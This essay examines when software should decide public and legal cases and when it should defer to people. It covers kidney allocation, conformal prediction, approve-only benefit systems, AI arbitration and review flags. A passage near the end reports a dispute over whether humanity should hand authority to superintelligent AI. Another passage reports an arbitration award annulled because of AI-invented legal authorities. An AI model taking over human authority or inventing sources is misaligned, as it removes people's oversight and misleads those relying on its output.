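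Canada has made reversibility a legal criterion. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, as it stood in April 2024, sorts federal systems into four levels by their likely impact. A project's level depends on its total score in the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. Level I decisions often have effects that are "reversible and brief", while the effects of Level IV decisions are "irreversible and perpetual". Software may make decisions at the first two levels without direct human involvement, but a person must make the final decision at the upper two. The cost rule is more flexible because it can let a system approve a claim but not deny one.

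### Which kidneys should skip the queue

The cost rule treats the program's estimate of *p* as exact, but an estimate based on few past cases could be far off. A study of kidney transplants offers one way to deal with this.

Nearly 30% of the kidneys recovered from deceased donors in the United States in 2023 were never transplanted. The organisation handling a kidney normally offers it to patients in a ranked order, and the kidney deteriorates while they or their doctors turn it down. The organisation can instead give it to someone further down the list, which may save the kidney but bypasses patients with higher priority.

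*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) tested software that recommends whether a kidney should stay in sequence or go out of sequence. The recommendation depends on *p*, the probability that someone in the first 100 places on the list accepts the kidney. The penalty is 1 if the kidney stays in sequence and none of them accepts it, and β if it goes out of sequence when one of them would have accepted it. The expected penalties are 1 − *p* and β*p*, so the kidney should stay in sequence when *p* is at least 1/(1 + β). The main analysis set β at 0.5, which makes the threshold two-thirds.

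The researchers used two models made of readable rules based on facts such as the donor's age and kidney function. Each rule picks out a group of similar kidneys, and for each group they calculated a 99% confidence interval for the share that were accepted early. A model recommends a route only if the whole interval lies on one side of the threshold.

Suppose 75 of 100 kidneys in a group were accepted early. The interval runs from about 63% to 84%, which includes two-thirds, so the model abstains. If 750 of 1,000 were accepted early, the rate is the same, but the interval narrows to 71% to 78%. All of that range is above two-thirds, so there is enough evidence for the model to keep the kidney in sequence.

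The software settled a case if both models chose the same route, or if one chose a route and the other abstained. It deferred the case if both abstained or if they chose opposite routes. In a test on 21,574 kidneys, it settled 93.5%.

| What the two models did | Kidneys | Share | Accuracy | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both chose the same route | 17,121 | 79.4% | 84.9% | 0.114 |
| Only the decision tree chose a route | 1,689 | 7.8% | 56.5% | 0.287 |
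| Only the other rule set chose a route | 1,371 | 6.4% | 60.6% | 0.267 |
| Deferred | 1,393 | 6.5% | 70.4% | 0.202 |

The software did worst on kidneys it settled with only one model, and better on those it deferred. One reason is that a narrow interval means the group's rate is well known, but the outcome for a particular kidney may still be unpredictable. If 60% of a group would find an early taker, the software will send the whole group out of sequence, and that 60% will bypass patients unnecessarily. More data on the same group will not change this. The expected penalty is 0.30 per kidney, so review would be worthwhile if a specialist could tell these kidneys apart and the review itself added a smaller penalty. The kidney study does not assign a penalty to review, so its rule cannot make this comparison. Settling cases only when both models agreed would have deferred 20.6% of the kidneys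 and reduced the average penalty from 0.143 to 0.135.

#### What the kidney study leaves open

These results assume that past decisions were right. If surgeons turned down a good kidney for a bad reason, the data record it as hard to place, and software that learns to send similar kidneys out of sequence will score well. Pollack and colleagues had an AI agent compare the software's 113 rules with medical research. The agent suggested keeping 62, referring 43 to doctors and considering the opposite action for eight. Six of those eight concern donors with acute kidney injury, whose kidneys may work as well as others after a transplant. The researchers describe the audit as a proof of concept, and doctors have not yet checked it.

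A more complex model, XGBoost, stood in for human reviewers on the deferred kidneys and produced the 70.4% in the table. So the study estimates how many cases people would have to handle, but not how well they would handle them.

The data also exclude donors whose kidneys officials had already tried to place out of sequence, which may have removed some of the hardest cases. The test kidneys came from the same years as those used to build the models. The share of kidneys accepted early fell from 71.8% in 2016–2019 to 57.8% in 2023–2025, so a model built on past years could be wrong about the next year.

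The researchers estimate that the software could have flagged about 3,700 of the kidneys that went unused in 2023. But it does not choose a recipient, so nobody knows how many of those kidneys would have reached a patient in time.

### From the reject option to learning to defer

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) traces the idea of letting a program decline some cases to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 studied the trade-off between a program's accuracy and the share of cases it rejects. If every error counts as a loss of 1 and every rejection as a loss of 0.2, the program should answer only when it is at least 80% sure. This *reject option* is the rule with *G*, *D* and *r* when both errors are equally bad. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) points out that Chow's rule assumes that whoever takes over the case is always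 right.

*Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits Madras and colleagues with introducing *learning to defer*, which includes the human expert's decisions in the calculation of costs. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) shows that if all errors are equally bad and review is free, the best policy is to follow whichever of the program and the expert is more likely to be right about the case.

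Suppose a program is 80% sure about two benefit claims. One depends on a doctor's letter, and caseworkers get such claims right 95% of the time. The other depends on a complicated income calculation, and they get those right 70% of the time. Chow's rule treats the two claims alike because it depends only on the program's confidence. A program that has learned to defer sends the first claim to a caseworker and settles the second itself.

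To learn this, the program needs records of caseworkers' decisions on claims where someone later established the right answer. Few offices are likely to have many such records, and they go out of date as staff change. Caseworkers may also perform differently once the program handles the easy claims and they spend all day on hard ones.

An office can also leave only part of a case to a person. Tan, Sagan and colleagues studied this in *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026), using reviews of up to 3,408 papers submitted to an AI conference. A language model scored each paper on ten aspects, such as clarity and originality, and a statistical model predicted the average score the paper's reviewers gave. Adding human judgements on three well-chosen aspects made the predictions almost as accurate as adding them on all ten.

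A person adds more on aspects where the AI gives nearly every paper the same score but reviewers see real differences. If the AI instead always scores clarity one point too high, the office can subtract a point without asking anyone. So the best aspects to refer to people were not always those where the AI and the reviewers differed most. The results are probably optimistic, because another AI extracted the human judgements from the same reviews whose scores the model had to predict. The test also measured agreement with reviewers, who may be wrong about a paper.

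### What conformal prediction guarantees

All these methods require knowing how far to trust the program's probabilities. *Conformal prediction* replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one.

Suppose an office has 99 past claims whose correct outcomes it knows and wants a 90% guarantee. For each claim, it looks up the probability that the program gave to the correct answer. It then finds the cut-off that 90 of the 99 probabilities meet, say 30%. For a new claim, the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 30%. If the program gives 85% to "eligible" and 15% to "ineligible", the set contains only "eligible", and the software can settle the claim. If the split is 60% and 40%, the set contains both answers and the claim goes to a person.

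If new claims come from the same population as the past ones, the set will contain the correct answer at least 90% of the time on average. This holds even for a poor program, which will usually produce more sets with both answers. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) uses these sets, the cost of review and reviewers' error rates to work out when it is worth deferring to a reviewer.

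The guarantee limits the error rate across all claims, so the rate among those the software settles can be higher. Suppose 500 of 1,000 sets contain both answers. Those sets are always correct, since one of the two answers must be right. A 90% guarantee allows 100 errors, and all of them could fall among the 500 claims the software settles, which would make one in five of its automatic decisions wrong.

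An average can also hide poor results for a small group. If the sets are right for 92% of 900 people and 72% of another 100, they are right for exactly 90% overall. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) warn about this problem in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, and *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) found it in forecasts of Alzheimer's disease. The guarantee held on average but failed for high-risk patients, including carriers of a gene variant associated with the disease. An adjusted method fixed the problem for most of these groups, but not for the rarest, some of which had fewer than 20 patients in the data used to set the cut-offs.

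*Fair Conformal Classification via Learning Representation-Based Groups* (2026) describes separate guarantees for groups named in advance as a practical compromise. These guarantees don't cover groups that nobody thought to name. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that an exact guarantee for a single person is impossible without assumptions about the population. According to *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025), a method that tried to provide one would have to give trivial answers. For a benefit claim, the answer would be "eligible or ineligible", which is always correct but doesn't help decide the claim.

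The guarantee can fail for everyone if the population changes. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested five kidney disease models whose prediction sets were meant to contain the correct answer for 90% of patients. The sets did so for between 80% and 98% of patients from the original dataset, depending on the model, but for only 21% to 25% of a different group of patients. An unlucky sample of past cases can also produce poor sets, as *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) notes.

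### Approve or queue, but never refuse

If a wrongful denial counts as a loss of 19 and a review as a loss of 0.2, software may deny a group of claims only if no more than about one claimant in 95 is eligible. To be 95% confident of this, an office would have to investigate about 285 of the denials and find no eligible claimant among them. Perhaps few groups of claims meet that standard, so an office can forbid software to deny any claim and lose little by it. The software then either approves a case or queues it for a person, as with the Medicaid renewals described earlier.

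Canada's immigration department, IRCC, uses a tool to process requests from visitors who want a record of their permission to stay. According to its *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*, the tool approves eligibility in routine cases and sends the others to officers without recommending a refusal. An officer still checks every applicant's security and criminal background and makes the final decision. For some other types of application, software can approve the whole request.

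The EU has written a similar rule into law for ETIAS, a planned travel permit for visitors who do not need a visa. Under Article 21, *Results of the automated processing*, the system issues the permit automatically if its checks find nothing. If the checks produce a hit, officials review it and, once they confirm it, decide the case by hand. *Regulation (EU) 2018/1240* (2018) forbids officials to decide automatically because of a hit on a risk indicator and requires them to assess each such person individually. For certain other hits, however, it requires them to refuse the permit once they confirm the match. Euronews' *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (2026) reported in August that the system had been delayed indefinitely, and Rowland (2026), in *ETIAS*, wrote in October that a launch in 2026 was unlikely.

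A ban on automatic refusals protects applicants less when there is not enough for everyone. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) proposes software for humanitarian aid that may build a queue for human review but "may not reject anyone on its own". Suppose 10,000 families need help, there is money for 2,900, and staff work down the queue until the money runs out. The other 7,100 families get nothing, although nobody has rejected them, and the software's ranking largely determines which families those are. Such rankings can be quite inaccurate. Nowak cites a programme in Togo that used phone data to find the poorest people and missed 53% of those it was meant to reach.

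A wrongful approval can also be worse than a wrongful refusal. If software licensed school bus drivers, it might be 19 times as bad. Reversing the relative severity of the errors reverses the bounds, so the software could refuse when *p* was at least 0.80 but approve only when *p* was at most about 0.01. And when a fixed rule and undisputed facts settle a refusal, sending it to a person may delay the decision without changing it.

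#### Who pays for the queue

Approve-only systems make wrongful grants. In the example, 50 of the 500 people the software approved were ineligible. Some applicants may learn what a routine case looks like and imitate it. IRCC keeps its rules secret partly to prevent this, but the secrecy makes it harder for honest applicants to understand how their cases were decided. A wrongful grant can also harm the recipient if the agency later demands the money back, as happened to Dutch parents.

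Waiting for a decision can harm applicants. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares the official assessment of the visa triage system at Canada's immigration department (IRCC) with applicants' discussions on Reddit. The assessment rated the system's effects as moderate and reversible at most, but New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reports that delays disrupted weddings, job offers and family reunions. Some of this harm is permanent, since a parent who misses a wedding cannot attend it when the visa arrives a month later. Reddit users are not a representative sample, and their discussions do not establish how much of the delay the triage caused.

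The queue can also produce unequal results even when officers treat everyone in it alike. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 eligible applicants. The software approves 800 from the first and 400 from the second. It refuses nobody and sends the rest to officers, who wrongly refuse 5% of them. That makes 10 wrongful refusals for the first country and 30 for the second.

Officers may also treat applicants differently depending on how software classifies them. *When is a decision automated?* describes a tool that the UK Home Office used from 2015 to 2020 to sort visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality. Officials examined applicants more or less closely depending on their level. In Canada, the immigration lawyer Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed told New Canadian Media that officers look for reasons to refuse once the software has flagged a file as high-risk. IRCC replied that officers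 assess every application fairly, whatever the applicant's country, and it says officers approve most of the visitor-record cases its tool sends them. Another lawyer said applicants have no formal way to challenge how the software classified them.

Checking queued files more closely can also make it look as if the software was right to queue them. If officers search only those files for false documents, they will find false documents only there, and a program trained on those records will keep queuing the same kinds of people. An office can test for this by adding a random sample of routine files to the queue without telling officers which ones they are. The office would then learn what the software misses among the people it approves, and whether officers refuse people because they are in the queue.

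## Reasons for human decision that accuracy does not settle

A rule that weighs errors, delay and staff time can leave out things that matter to the person whose case is being decided. Suppose a city uses software to decide claims for emergency rent money, and auditors find that it gets 4% of claims wrong while caseworkers get 8% wrong. The software rejects a claim from a hospital cleaner who is behind on her rent. She can't argue that caseworkers are more accurate on such claims, but she may object that nobody listened to her, that the rules were written without her situation in mind, or that the software judged her by what other tenants did. She may also ask who chose how strict the software should be and who is responsible for its decisions.

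The law professor Aziz Huq considered objections of this kind in his 2020 article *A Right to a Human Decision*. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* reports that he found no adequate justification for such a right. He was looking for a general right, so an objection that doesn't justify one may still be a good reason to have a human make some kinds of decision.

### A hearing and reasons

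The cleaner fell behind because her employer paid her three weeks late, and the form had no place for her to say so. Asking her might have produced a more accurate decision, but the software's 4% error rate already includes mistakes of that sort. The argument that accuracy does not settle is that a government refusing someone help owes her a hearing and an explanation, even if they would not change the result.

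In 2008 the law professor Danielle Citron called for "technological due process". Due process is the American constitutional requirement that the government use fair procedures before it takes away someone's liberty or property. Citron argued that automated systems were weakening it, because notices did not explain how the computer had reached its result and the officials who heard appeals tended to assume the computer was right. She proposed safeguards that do not require a person to make the first decision. Software would record the facts and rules behind each decision, and agencies would warn hearing officers about automation bias and make them explain in detail why they relied on a computer's output.

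A record of how the software reached its result may still not give the cleaner a reason. It might show that her score fell because she had moved twice in two years. That explains the refusal but justifies it only if someone at the city is prepared to argue that people who move often should get less help. Officials can defend a written rule once, for everyone. If thousands of learned weights produced the score, there may be nothing anyone could defend. A city that cares about giving reasons might therefore choose simpler software, even if it is somewhat less accurate.

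People do not reliably give the reasons for their decisions either. American juries usually give a verdict without explaining it, and a caseworker who refuses a claim on a hunch can write a plausible reason afterwards.

Listening is harder to separate from deciding. If the cleaner tells her story to a sympathetic employee who cannot change the result, she has not had a hearing. The city could let the software decide first and then, if she asks, give her a hearing with someone who can reverse the result. That way, people would not have to decide every claim.

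### Mercy and unforeseen cases

Suppose the cleaner applied nine days late because her son was in intensive care. The city's rules exclude late claims, so the auditors would count the software's refusal as correct, but would count it as an error if a caseworker took pity on her and paid. Some of the caseworkers' 8% error rate may therefore come from payments made out of mercy, and the software may look more accurate partly because it never makes such exceptions.

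Citron thought agencies should automate fixed rules and have people apply open-ended standards, such as whether someone had good cause for being late. Part of her argument was that programmers had to turn a standard into a rule before a computer could apply it, which removed the flexibility that made the standard useful. That part is weaker now, since a language model can read a letter about a sick child and apply a hardship standard to it. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue more broadly that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle and may never be.

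It is hard to say whether they are right about future systems, but a program may also lack the standing to make some decisions. An official who excuses a late claim gives up, on the city's behalf, its right to enforce the deadline. It is not obvious that a program can do this unless someone with authority has approved the exception. The same question arises at sentencing, which involves a value judgement about what an offender deserves.

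Mercy can be unfair because it depends on which official handles the case. In Virginia, the discretion that helped young offenders at sentencing also hurt Black offenders. If one caseworker excuses a parent's late claim because her child was sick, and another caseworker refuses a parent in the same position, the second parent has good reason to complain. A city can reduce this unfairness by letting staff waive a rule in a claimant's favour but never tighten one, and by recording every waiver. Staff might still be kinder to people like themselves, but an auditor could see this in the records.

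Recorded waivers can also improve the rules. If staff keep excusing parents with a child in intensive care, the council can write that exception into the rules and have the software apply it. Staff would then need discretion mainly for new situations.

### Evidence about other people

*Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), by Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan, criticises the use of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting what will happen to them. The researchers reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages and picked eight consequential examples, including COMPAS. They found the same seven problems in all eight and concluded that developers should have to show such a system is not harmful.

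Four of the problems mostly concern how well the software predicts. Social outcomes are hard to predict, the people in the data differ from those the software later assesses, the software can be less accurate for some groups, and people change their behaviour to get a better score. Software that makes fewer mistakes than staff has overcome much of this, at least for now and on average.

The other three problems can remain even if the predictions are good. A forecast that the cleaner will fall behind again does not show whether rent money would prevent it. The software may also predict a poor stand-in for what the city cares about, and then a 4% error rate measures the wrong thing. The last problem is a lack of *contestability*, which is a person's practical ability to learn the reasons for a decision, dispute it and have it corrected. The cleaner can use a payslip to correct the record of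 her income, but she has no document to disprove a forecast about next year.

A further objection to statistical evidence, even when it is about the past and very accurate, is that it can decide a person's case regardless of what she did. Suppose the city learns that 96 of the 100 tenants in one building illegally sublet their flats while claiming rent support. It cannot tell which 96, so it stops rent support for all 100. The city is wrong about 4% of the tenants, whereas caseworkers who investigated each one would be wrong about 8%. But nothing the four innocent tenants did could have made a difference to the decision. An investigator would at least look for evidence that depends on what each tenant did, such as whether she sleeps in the flat.

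People rely on generalisations too. A caseworker who believes a tenant because she seems honest is drawing on experience of other people who seemed honest. Huq considered the complaint that machine decisions are not individual enough, but did not think it supported a general right to a human decision. A human decision would not protect the four tenants either if the official used the same statistic. Dutch officials stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected the parents' childcare agencies, and having people make the decision did not protect those parents.

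The objection therefore applies to a kind of evidence, whether a person or an AI system uses it. It is strongest when a decision accuses someone of wrongdoing. It is weaker when the Social Security Administration uses statistics to speed up claims from people who are probably very ill, because this accuses nobody.

### Who chooses the values

Someone set the threshold in the city's software, and the elected council may never have discussed it. Programmers can also change the law by accident. Citron described a Colorado benefits system in which programmers had encoded more than 900 incorrect rules, none of which had gone through public rulemaking.

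*The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) argues that automation can weaken an agency's claim to hold power at all. Legislatures give agencies power largely because of their expertise and their ability to respond to circumstances. An agency that hands its decisions to software its own staff do not understand no longer offers either. Calo and Citron accept agencies' use of technology, but only if a tool strengthens the basis of the agency's legitimacy.

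Democratic control doesn't require an official to decide each claim, though. The council could debate how much worse a wrongful refusal is than a wrongful payment, vote on a ratio for the software to apply, and publish it. Fifty caseworkers might each apply a different ratio, and voters would have no way to find them out. In this respect, elected politicians could control software more easily than caseworkers.

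Politicians often choose a vague word, such as "hardship", because they cannot agree on anything more exact. Officials and courts then work out its meaning over many cases. Whoever replaces the word with a number makes the choice that the politicians avoided, and that person may work for a contractor. The city therefore needs people with public authority to make this choice openly, but they can make it before the cleaner applies.

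In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued about handing decisions to AI on a much larger scale. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026, Axios) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. It also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Newsweek). Anthropic said that Amodei had often advocated human control and that it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.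 Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. He said the Axios report had blurred the difference between AI governing society, which he opposes, and AI completing a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, which he thinks can save lives. Axios stood by its report.

Amodei's distinction is clear for a cancer drug but less clear for a government office. Deciding the cleaner's claim is a task with a beginning and an end, but it is also an exercise of public power over her. A city could automate thousands of such tasks without deciding that software should govern. Amodei also said that society should never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency. That principle would apply to each of these tasks, even if nobody called them governing.

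### Someone to answer for the decision

If a careless caseworker refuses the cleaner's claim, she can complain about the caseworker, and a manager can discipline them. If software refuses it, the official who bought the software can blame the company, the company can blame the city's data, and the staff who entered the data can say they never saw her claim.

Adding a caseworker to approve the software's decisions may only provide someone to blame, as Green warned. A caseworker with one minute per file has little control over the result, so holding them responsible would be unfair. The city could instead name a senior official who approves the threshold, can switch the software off and must explain its errors to the council. It could also require the software's maker to accept liability by contract, as the maker of the eye-screening system IDx-DR does.

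Naming someone responsible is not enough by itself. Robodebt ran for four years even though ministers were responsible for it and its errors were well publicised. It is also easy to overstate how accountable human deciders are. American judges, for example, are generally immune from damages claims over their judicial decisions, even when they make serious mistakes.

### A better decision, human or not

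Human officials are also inconsistent and opaque. Some bail judges became stricter after another defendant committed a violent crime, and someone jailed for that reason probably wouldn't find it in the judge's stated explanation. A right to a human decision would sometimes give people a worse decision that was no easier to understand.

Huq proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead. His "well-calibrated" covers more than statistical calibration, because he also uses the right to address due process, privacy and discrimination. In the online magazine Psyche, the proposal appears as a claim to "a well-calibrated instrument" more than to a correct decision. Every instrument makes some mistakes, so to win, the cleaner would have to show that the software itself was defective, not merely that it had made a mistake about her.

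Individual appeals can increase the number of errors, which is one reason to look at the whole instrument. The essay's example is wealthy parents who contest low marks that their children deserved. Suppose software marks 1,000 exams and gets 80 wrong, half of them too high and half too low. A hundred families appeal, 20 over marks that were too low and 80 over marks that were right. If teachers raise 15 of the 20 and 24 of the 80, the number of wrong marks goes up from 80 to 89, and families who know how to complain get most of the benefit.

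Reviewing the software would help future students more than letting confident parents argue about their own child's mark. But it does little for people the software has already wronged. For example, if a court orders the city to repair its software, the cleaner still has no money for rent. The city could reduce the problem with appeals by also re-examining a random sample of refusals, which would reach people who never complain, and by checking its reviewers' work.

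Solove and Matsumi do not accept that human failings justify machine decisions. They argue that automation changes the nature of a decision by favouring facts that are easy to quantify. If caseworkers judge whether a family needs help, while software checks whether the family resembles those that got help before, their error rates may not be comparable. This objection is strong when a judgement is open-ended but weak when the only question is whether income is below a limit.

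If each applicant could choose between a person and the software, those who do not qualify would pick whichever was easier to fool. Applicants with good claims might well prefer the software, since it makes half as many mistakes, and The Regulatory Review suggests that public preferences could eventually turn that way.

### What the human is for

Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, identify nine roles that a person might play in an automated process. They argue that lawmakers should say which role they have in mind, because a person who is good at one may be useless at another. In the cleaner's case the roles would work like this:

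| Role | What the person would do | Power over her claim that the role needs |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch mistakes, bias and missing facts | Power to change the result |
| Resilience | Stop the software when it fails | Power to stop the system |
| Justificatory | Give reasons that the city will defend | None, if the reasons are the real ones |
| Dignitary | Listen to her and treat her with respect | Power to change the result, if this includes a hearing |
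| Accountability | Take the blame or pay for errors | None, but control over the system |
| Stand-in | Represent human values in the process | Power to decide, or the role is only for show |
| Friction | Slow the process down | None, since a waiting period could do it |
| Warm body | Keep a job that automation would remove | None |
| Interface | Help her use the system and understand the answer | None |

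Most laws seem intended to have a person correct the software's mistakes, but this reason for human review depends on accuracy. If the software makes fewer mistakes than caseworkers do, and reviewers add more mistakes than they remove, correction gives the city no reason to involve a caseworker. The other strong reasons to give a person power over an individual claim are that the person can hear the claimant and can show mercy.

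Some of the roles also conflict. A person who helps the cleaner complete her claim quickly is a poor choice to slow the process down. If the city asks a junior employee both to give callers friendly help and to be accountable for refusals, that employee controls the outcome of neither job.

### When both sides agree to use AI

The right to a hearing belongs to the person affected, who might be willing to give it up. Arbitration is a useful test because it already depends on agreement between two parties, who choose a private person to settle their dispute and accept that the result will bind them.

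The American Arbitration Association (AAA) offers an AI Arbitrator for two-party construction disputes that can be decided from documents alone. The AAA's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* explains that the developers trained it on past construction awards and refined it with expert-labelled examples. It summarises each side's case, and the parties check the summaries. It then drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews, changes if necessary and signs. According to the AAA's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* (2025), the award is always the human arbitrator's.

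So the draft is formally advisory, but whether it is advisory in practice will depend on how closely arbitrators check it. Evidence about that may be slow to arrive. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the system had not produced a single award by March 2026, partly because both parties must agree to use it. Two builders might both want a quick, cheap process when they sign a contract, but once a dispute begins, the one who expects to lose has less reason to want a quick answer. The AAA expected to extend the system to other kinds of case later in 2026. It also offers a non-binding simulator that predicts an outcome from one party's documents.

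Parties might go further and agree to let software decide alone. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) quotes the law professor Amy Schmitz, who notes that a 1925 federal law requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements according to their terms. That seems to favour enforcing such an award, but she questions whether courts would enforce one that no person had signed. In an early American case, a party accused an arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide a dispute, but a federal court dismissed the challenge in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, so the case offers no guidance.

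In 2026 a Quebec court went further and annulled an award because the arbitrator had relied on legal authorities that did not exist and that AI had apparently invented. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* describes this as apparently the first time a court had set aside an award drafted with AI. According to Barry Sookman (2026), the ruling rests on the principle that "he who decides must hear", so people who choose an arbitrator are entitled to have that arbitrator decide. But Arbitration Matters' *Arbitrator’s use of AI in award undermined arbitral process, justified annulment* points out that the court asked whether the arbitrator had respected the procedure the parties chose, and did not prohibit arbitrators from using AI. If the parties had knowingly chosen software, the answer might have been different.

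A California law that the governor approved on 30 September 2026 forbids arbitrators to delegate "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI, and the text, reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), has no exception for parties who agree. The AAA opposed the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The law firm Reed Smith (2026) thought an earlier version would rule out the AI Arbitrator in California. The AAA could argue that its arbitrators delegate nothing because they make the final decision, but working out the reasoning for an award seems to be part of deciding it. A categorical ban might also conflict with the 1925 federal law, as the law professor David Horton told Bloomberg Government before the bill passed.

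California's ban is hard to defend as a way to protect two construction companies' right to a hearing, since companies with lawyers could give up that right knowingly. The case for a ban is much stronger when a worker or customer finds an AI arbitration clause in a contract they had no chance to negotiate. The AAA expects its system to eventually cover employment and consumer disputes. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) argues that nobody should induce vulnerable people to give up basic rights, even if they would be better off by some calculation. But a worker with a $900 claim may be unable to afford a human arbitrator, so a ban could leave that worker with no hearing at all.

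Whether someone has really consented depends largely on what happens if they refuse. If the construction companies refuse, they can go to an ordinary arbitrator. The cleaner could tick a box agreeing to let software decide her claim, but her agreement would mean very little if her only alternative was going without rent money. She also cannot agree to the values in the city's software on behalf of other residents, since its mistakes affect them too and they may need help themselves next year.

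## How a model should signal that its output must not settle a case

An office may decide, for accuracy or fairness, that software should not settle certain claims. Staff can act on that decision only if they know which claims it covers. The kidney software could use confidence intervals because it sorted kidneys into groups with known acceptance rates. A language model that reads a whole file and writes a recommendation has no such groups, and a wrong recommendation can be worded just as confidently as a right one.

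### Reasons to stop an output

Suppose a benefits office has a language model read each claim and recommend a decision. The table lists five grounds for holding a recommendation until a person has dealt with it.

| Ground | What the model can detect | What only the surrounding system can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Use outside the tested purpose | A kind of claim that its instructions do not cover | Which claims the office tested, and what has changed since |
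| Missing, disputed or unusual input | A blank field, an odd value or two documents that conflict | A letter nobody has scanned, or a dispute recorded elsewhere |
| Uncertainty that could change the action | Evidence on both sides of a legal limit | How often similar estimates were right, and the threshold for this action |
| A question that needs discretion | Words such as "hardship" or "good cause" in the rule | Who has authority to answer it |
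| A request for a final decision without the required review | An instruction to issue the decision | Whether a qualified person has reviewed the file |

A model whose instructions cover food assistance can detect that a claimant is asking for help with rent, but nothing in the claimant's file shows that the office tested an older version of the model. Results from that older version may no longer hold. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested leading language models on eligibility rules with exceptions, and several results did not recur six weeks later with the same prompt and test software. In the first tests, in March, no model declared an ineligible applicant eligible. In a later set of deliberately difficult cases, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 all made that mistake on the same scenario. An office therefore has to record which version it tested and stop relying on the results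 when the version changes. Colorado's new act will help with part of this by requiring developers to document the uses their tools are unsuited to.

A model can detect missing information more easily when the question itself reveals the gap. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner whose dog has a prescription for 5 milligrams of a drug per kilogram, and who asks how much to give her without mentioning her weight. A model can notice that the weight is missing, but it cannot tell from the question that the vet called yesterday to change the dose. A form can also lack important information even when every field is filled in. The Arkansas assessor who recorded that an amputee had no foot problems had completed that field, so software would not have found a blank to flag.

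A model should flag a doubt only when it could change the decision. If the income limit is €1,500 and two payslips leave it unclear whether a claimant earns €900 or €1,100, the claimant qualifies either way. If the payslips suggest €1,450 or €1,550, the doubt could change the decision, so the model should flag the claim. Flagging both claims would double the staff's work with no added benefit.

A model can also recognise that "hardship" calls for a judgement, but it cannot tell from the word alone whether the city council has already approved an exception for parents with a child in intensive care. Such an exception would turn part of the judgement into a rule. If the model's instructions include the sentence "a caseworker has approved this refusal", the model has no other evidence of the approval. The case-management system can use its login records to check whether a caseworker opened the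 file.

The model and the surrounding system should each be able to stop the model's output from settling a case, and neither should be able to cancel the other's signal.

### What a warning is worth

The simplest signal is a sentence on every recommendation that it may be wrong. Suppose 100 of the model's 1,000 recommendations are wrong. A caseworker who opens a claim and sees the warning knows that the chance of an error is 10%, which was also the chance before she looked. In general:

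chance of error given a warning = share of errors that get a warning × overall error rate ÷ share of all outputs that get a warning

If every output gets a warning, both shares are 100% and the formula returns the overall error rate. The cautions that Wisconsin requires with COMPAS scores have this weakness because they accompany every score.

Now suppose the model flags only 150 recommendations, and 70 of those are wrong.

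| | Wrong | Right | Total | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 | 80 | 150 | 47% |
| Not flagged | 30 | 820 | 850 | 3.5% |
| All outputs | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 10% |

The chance of an error is now 47% in flagged cases and 3.5% in unflagged ones, compared with 10% overall. If the office had picked the 150 cases at random, it would have caught about 15 errors and left about 85 in the other 850, so the error rate would have been about 10% in both groups.

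The model leaves 30 errors unflagged, so nobody has a reason to look for them. Whether the office can accept these errors depends on whether they are wrongful payments or wrongful refusals. Thirty wrongful payments may cost less than reviewing 850 more claims, but thirty wrongful refusals may not. An office that doesn't let software refuse claims would review every refusal anyway, flagged or not.

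The office could make the model flag more recommendations. Suppose it flags 600 instead of 150, and these include 95 errors. That leaves five errors among the 400 unflagged recommendations, or about 1.3%. The extra 450 flags include 25 errors, or one in 18. If the office has 25 hours for reviews, it can spend ten minutes on each of 150 claims but only two and a half on each of 600. Suppose reviewers correct 80% of the errors they see when they have ten minutes per claim and 40% when they have two and a half, and overturn 3% of the correct recommendations in either case.

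| | 150 flags | 600 flags |
|---|---|---|
| Errors without a flag | 30 | 5 |
| Flagged errors that reviewers miss | 14 | 57 |
| Correct recommendations that reviewers overturn | 2 | 15 |
| Errors after review | 46 | 77 |
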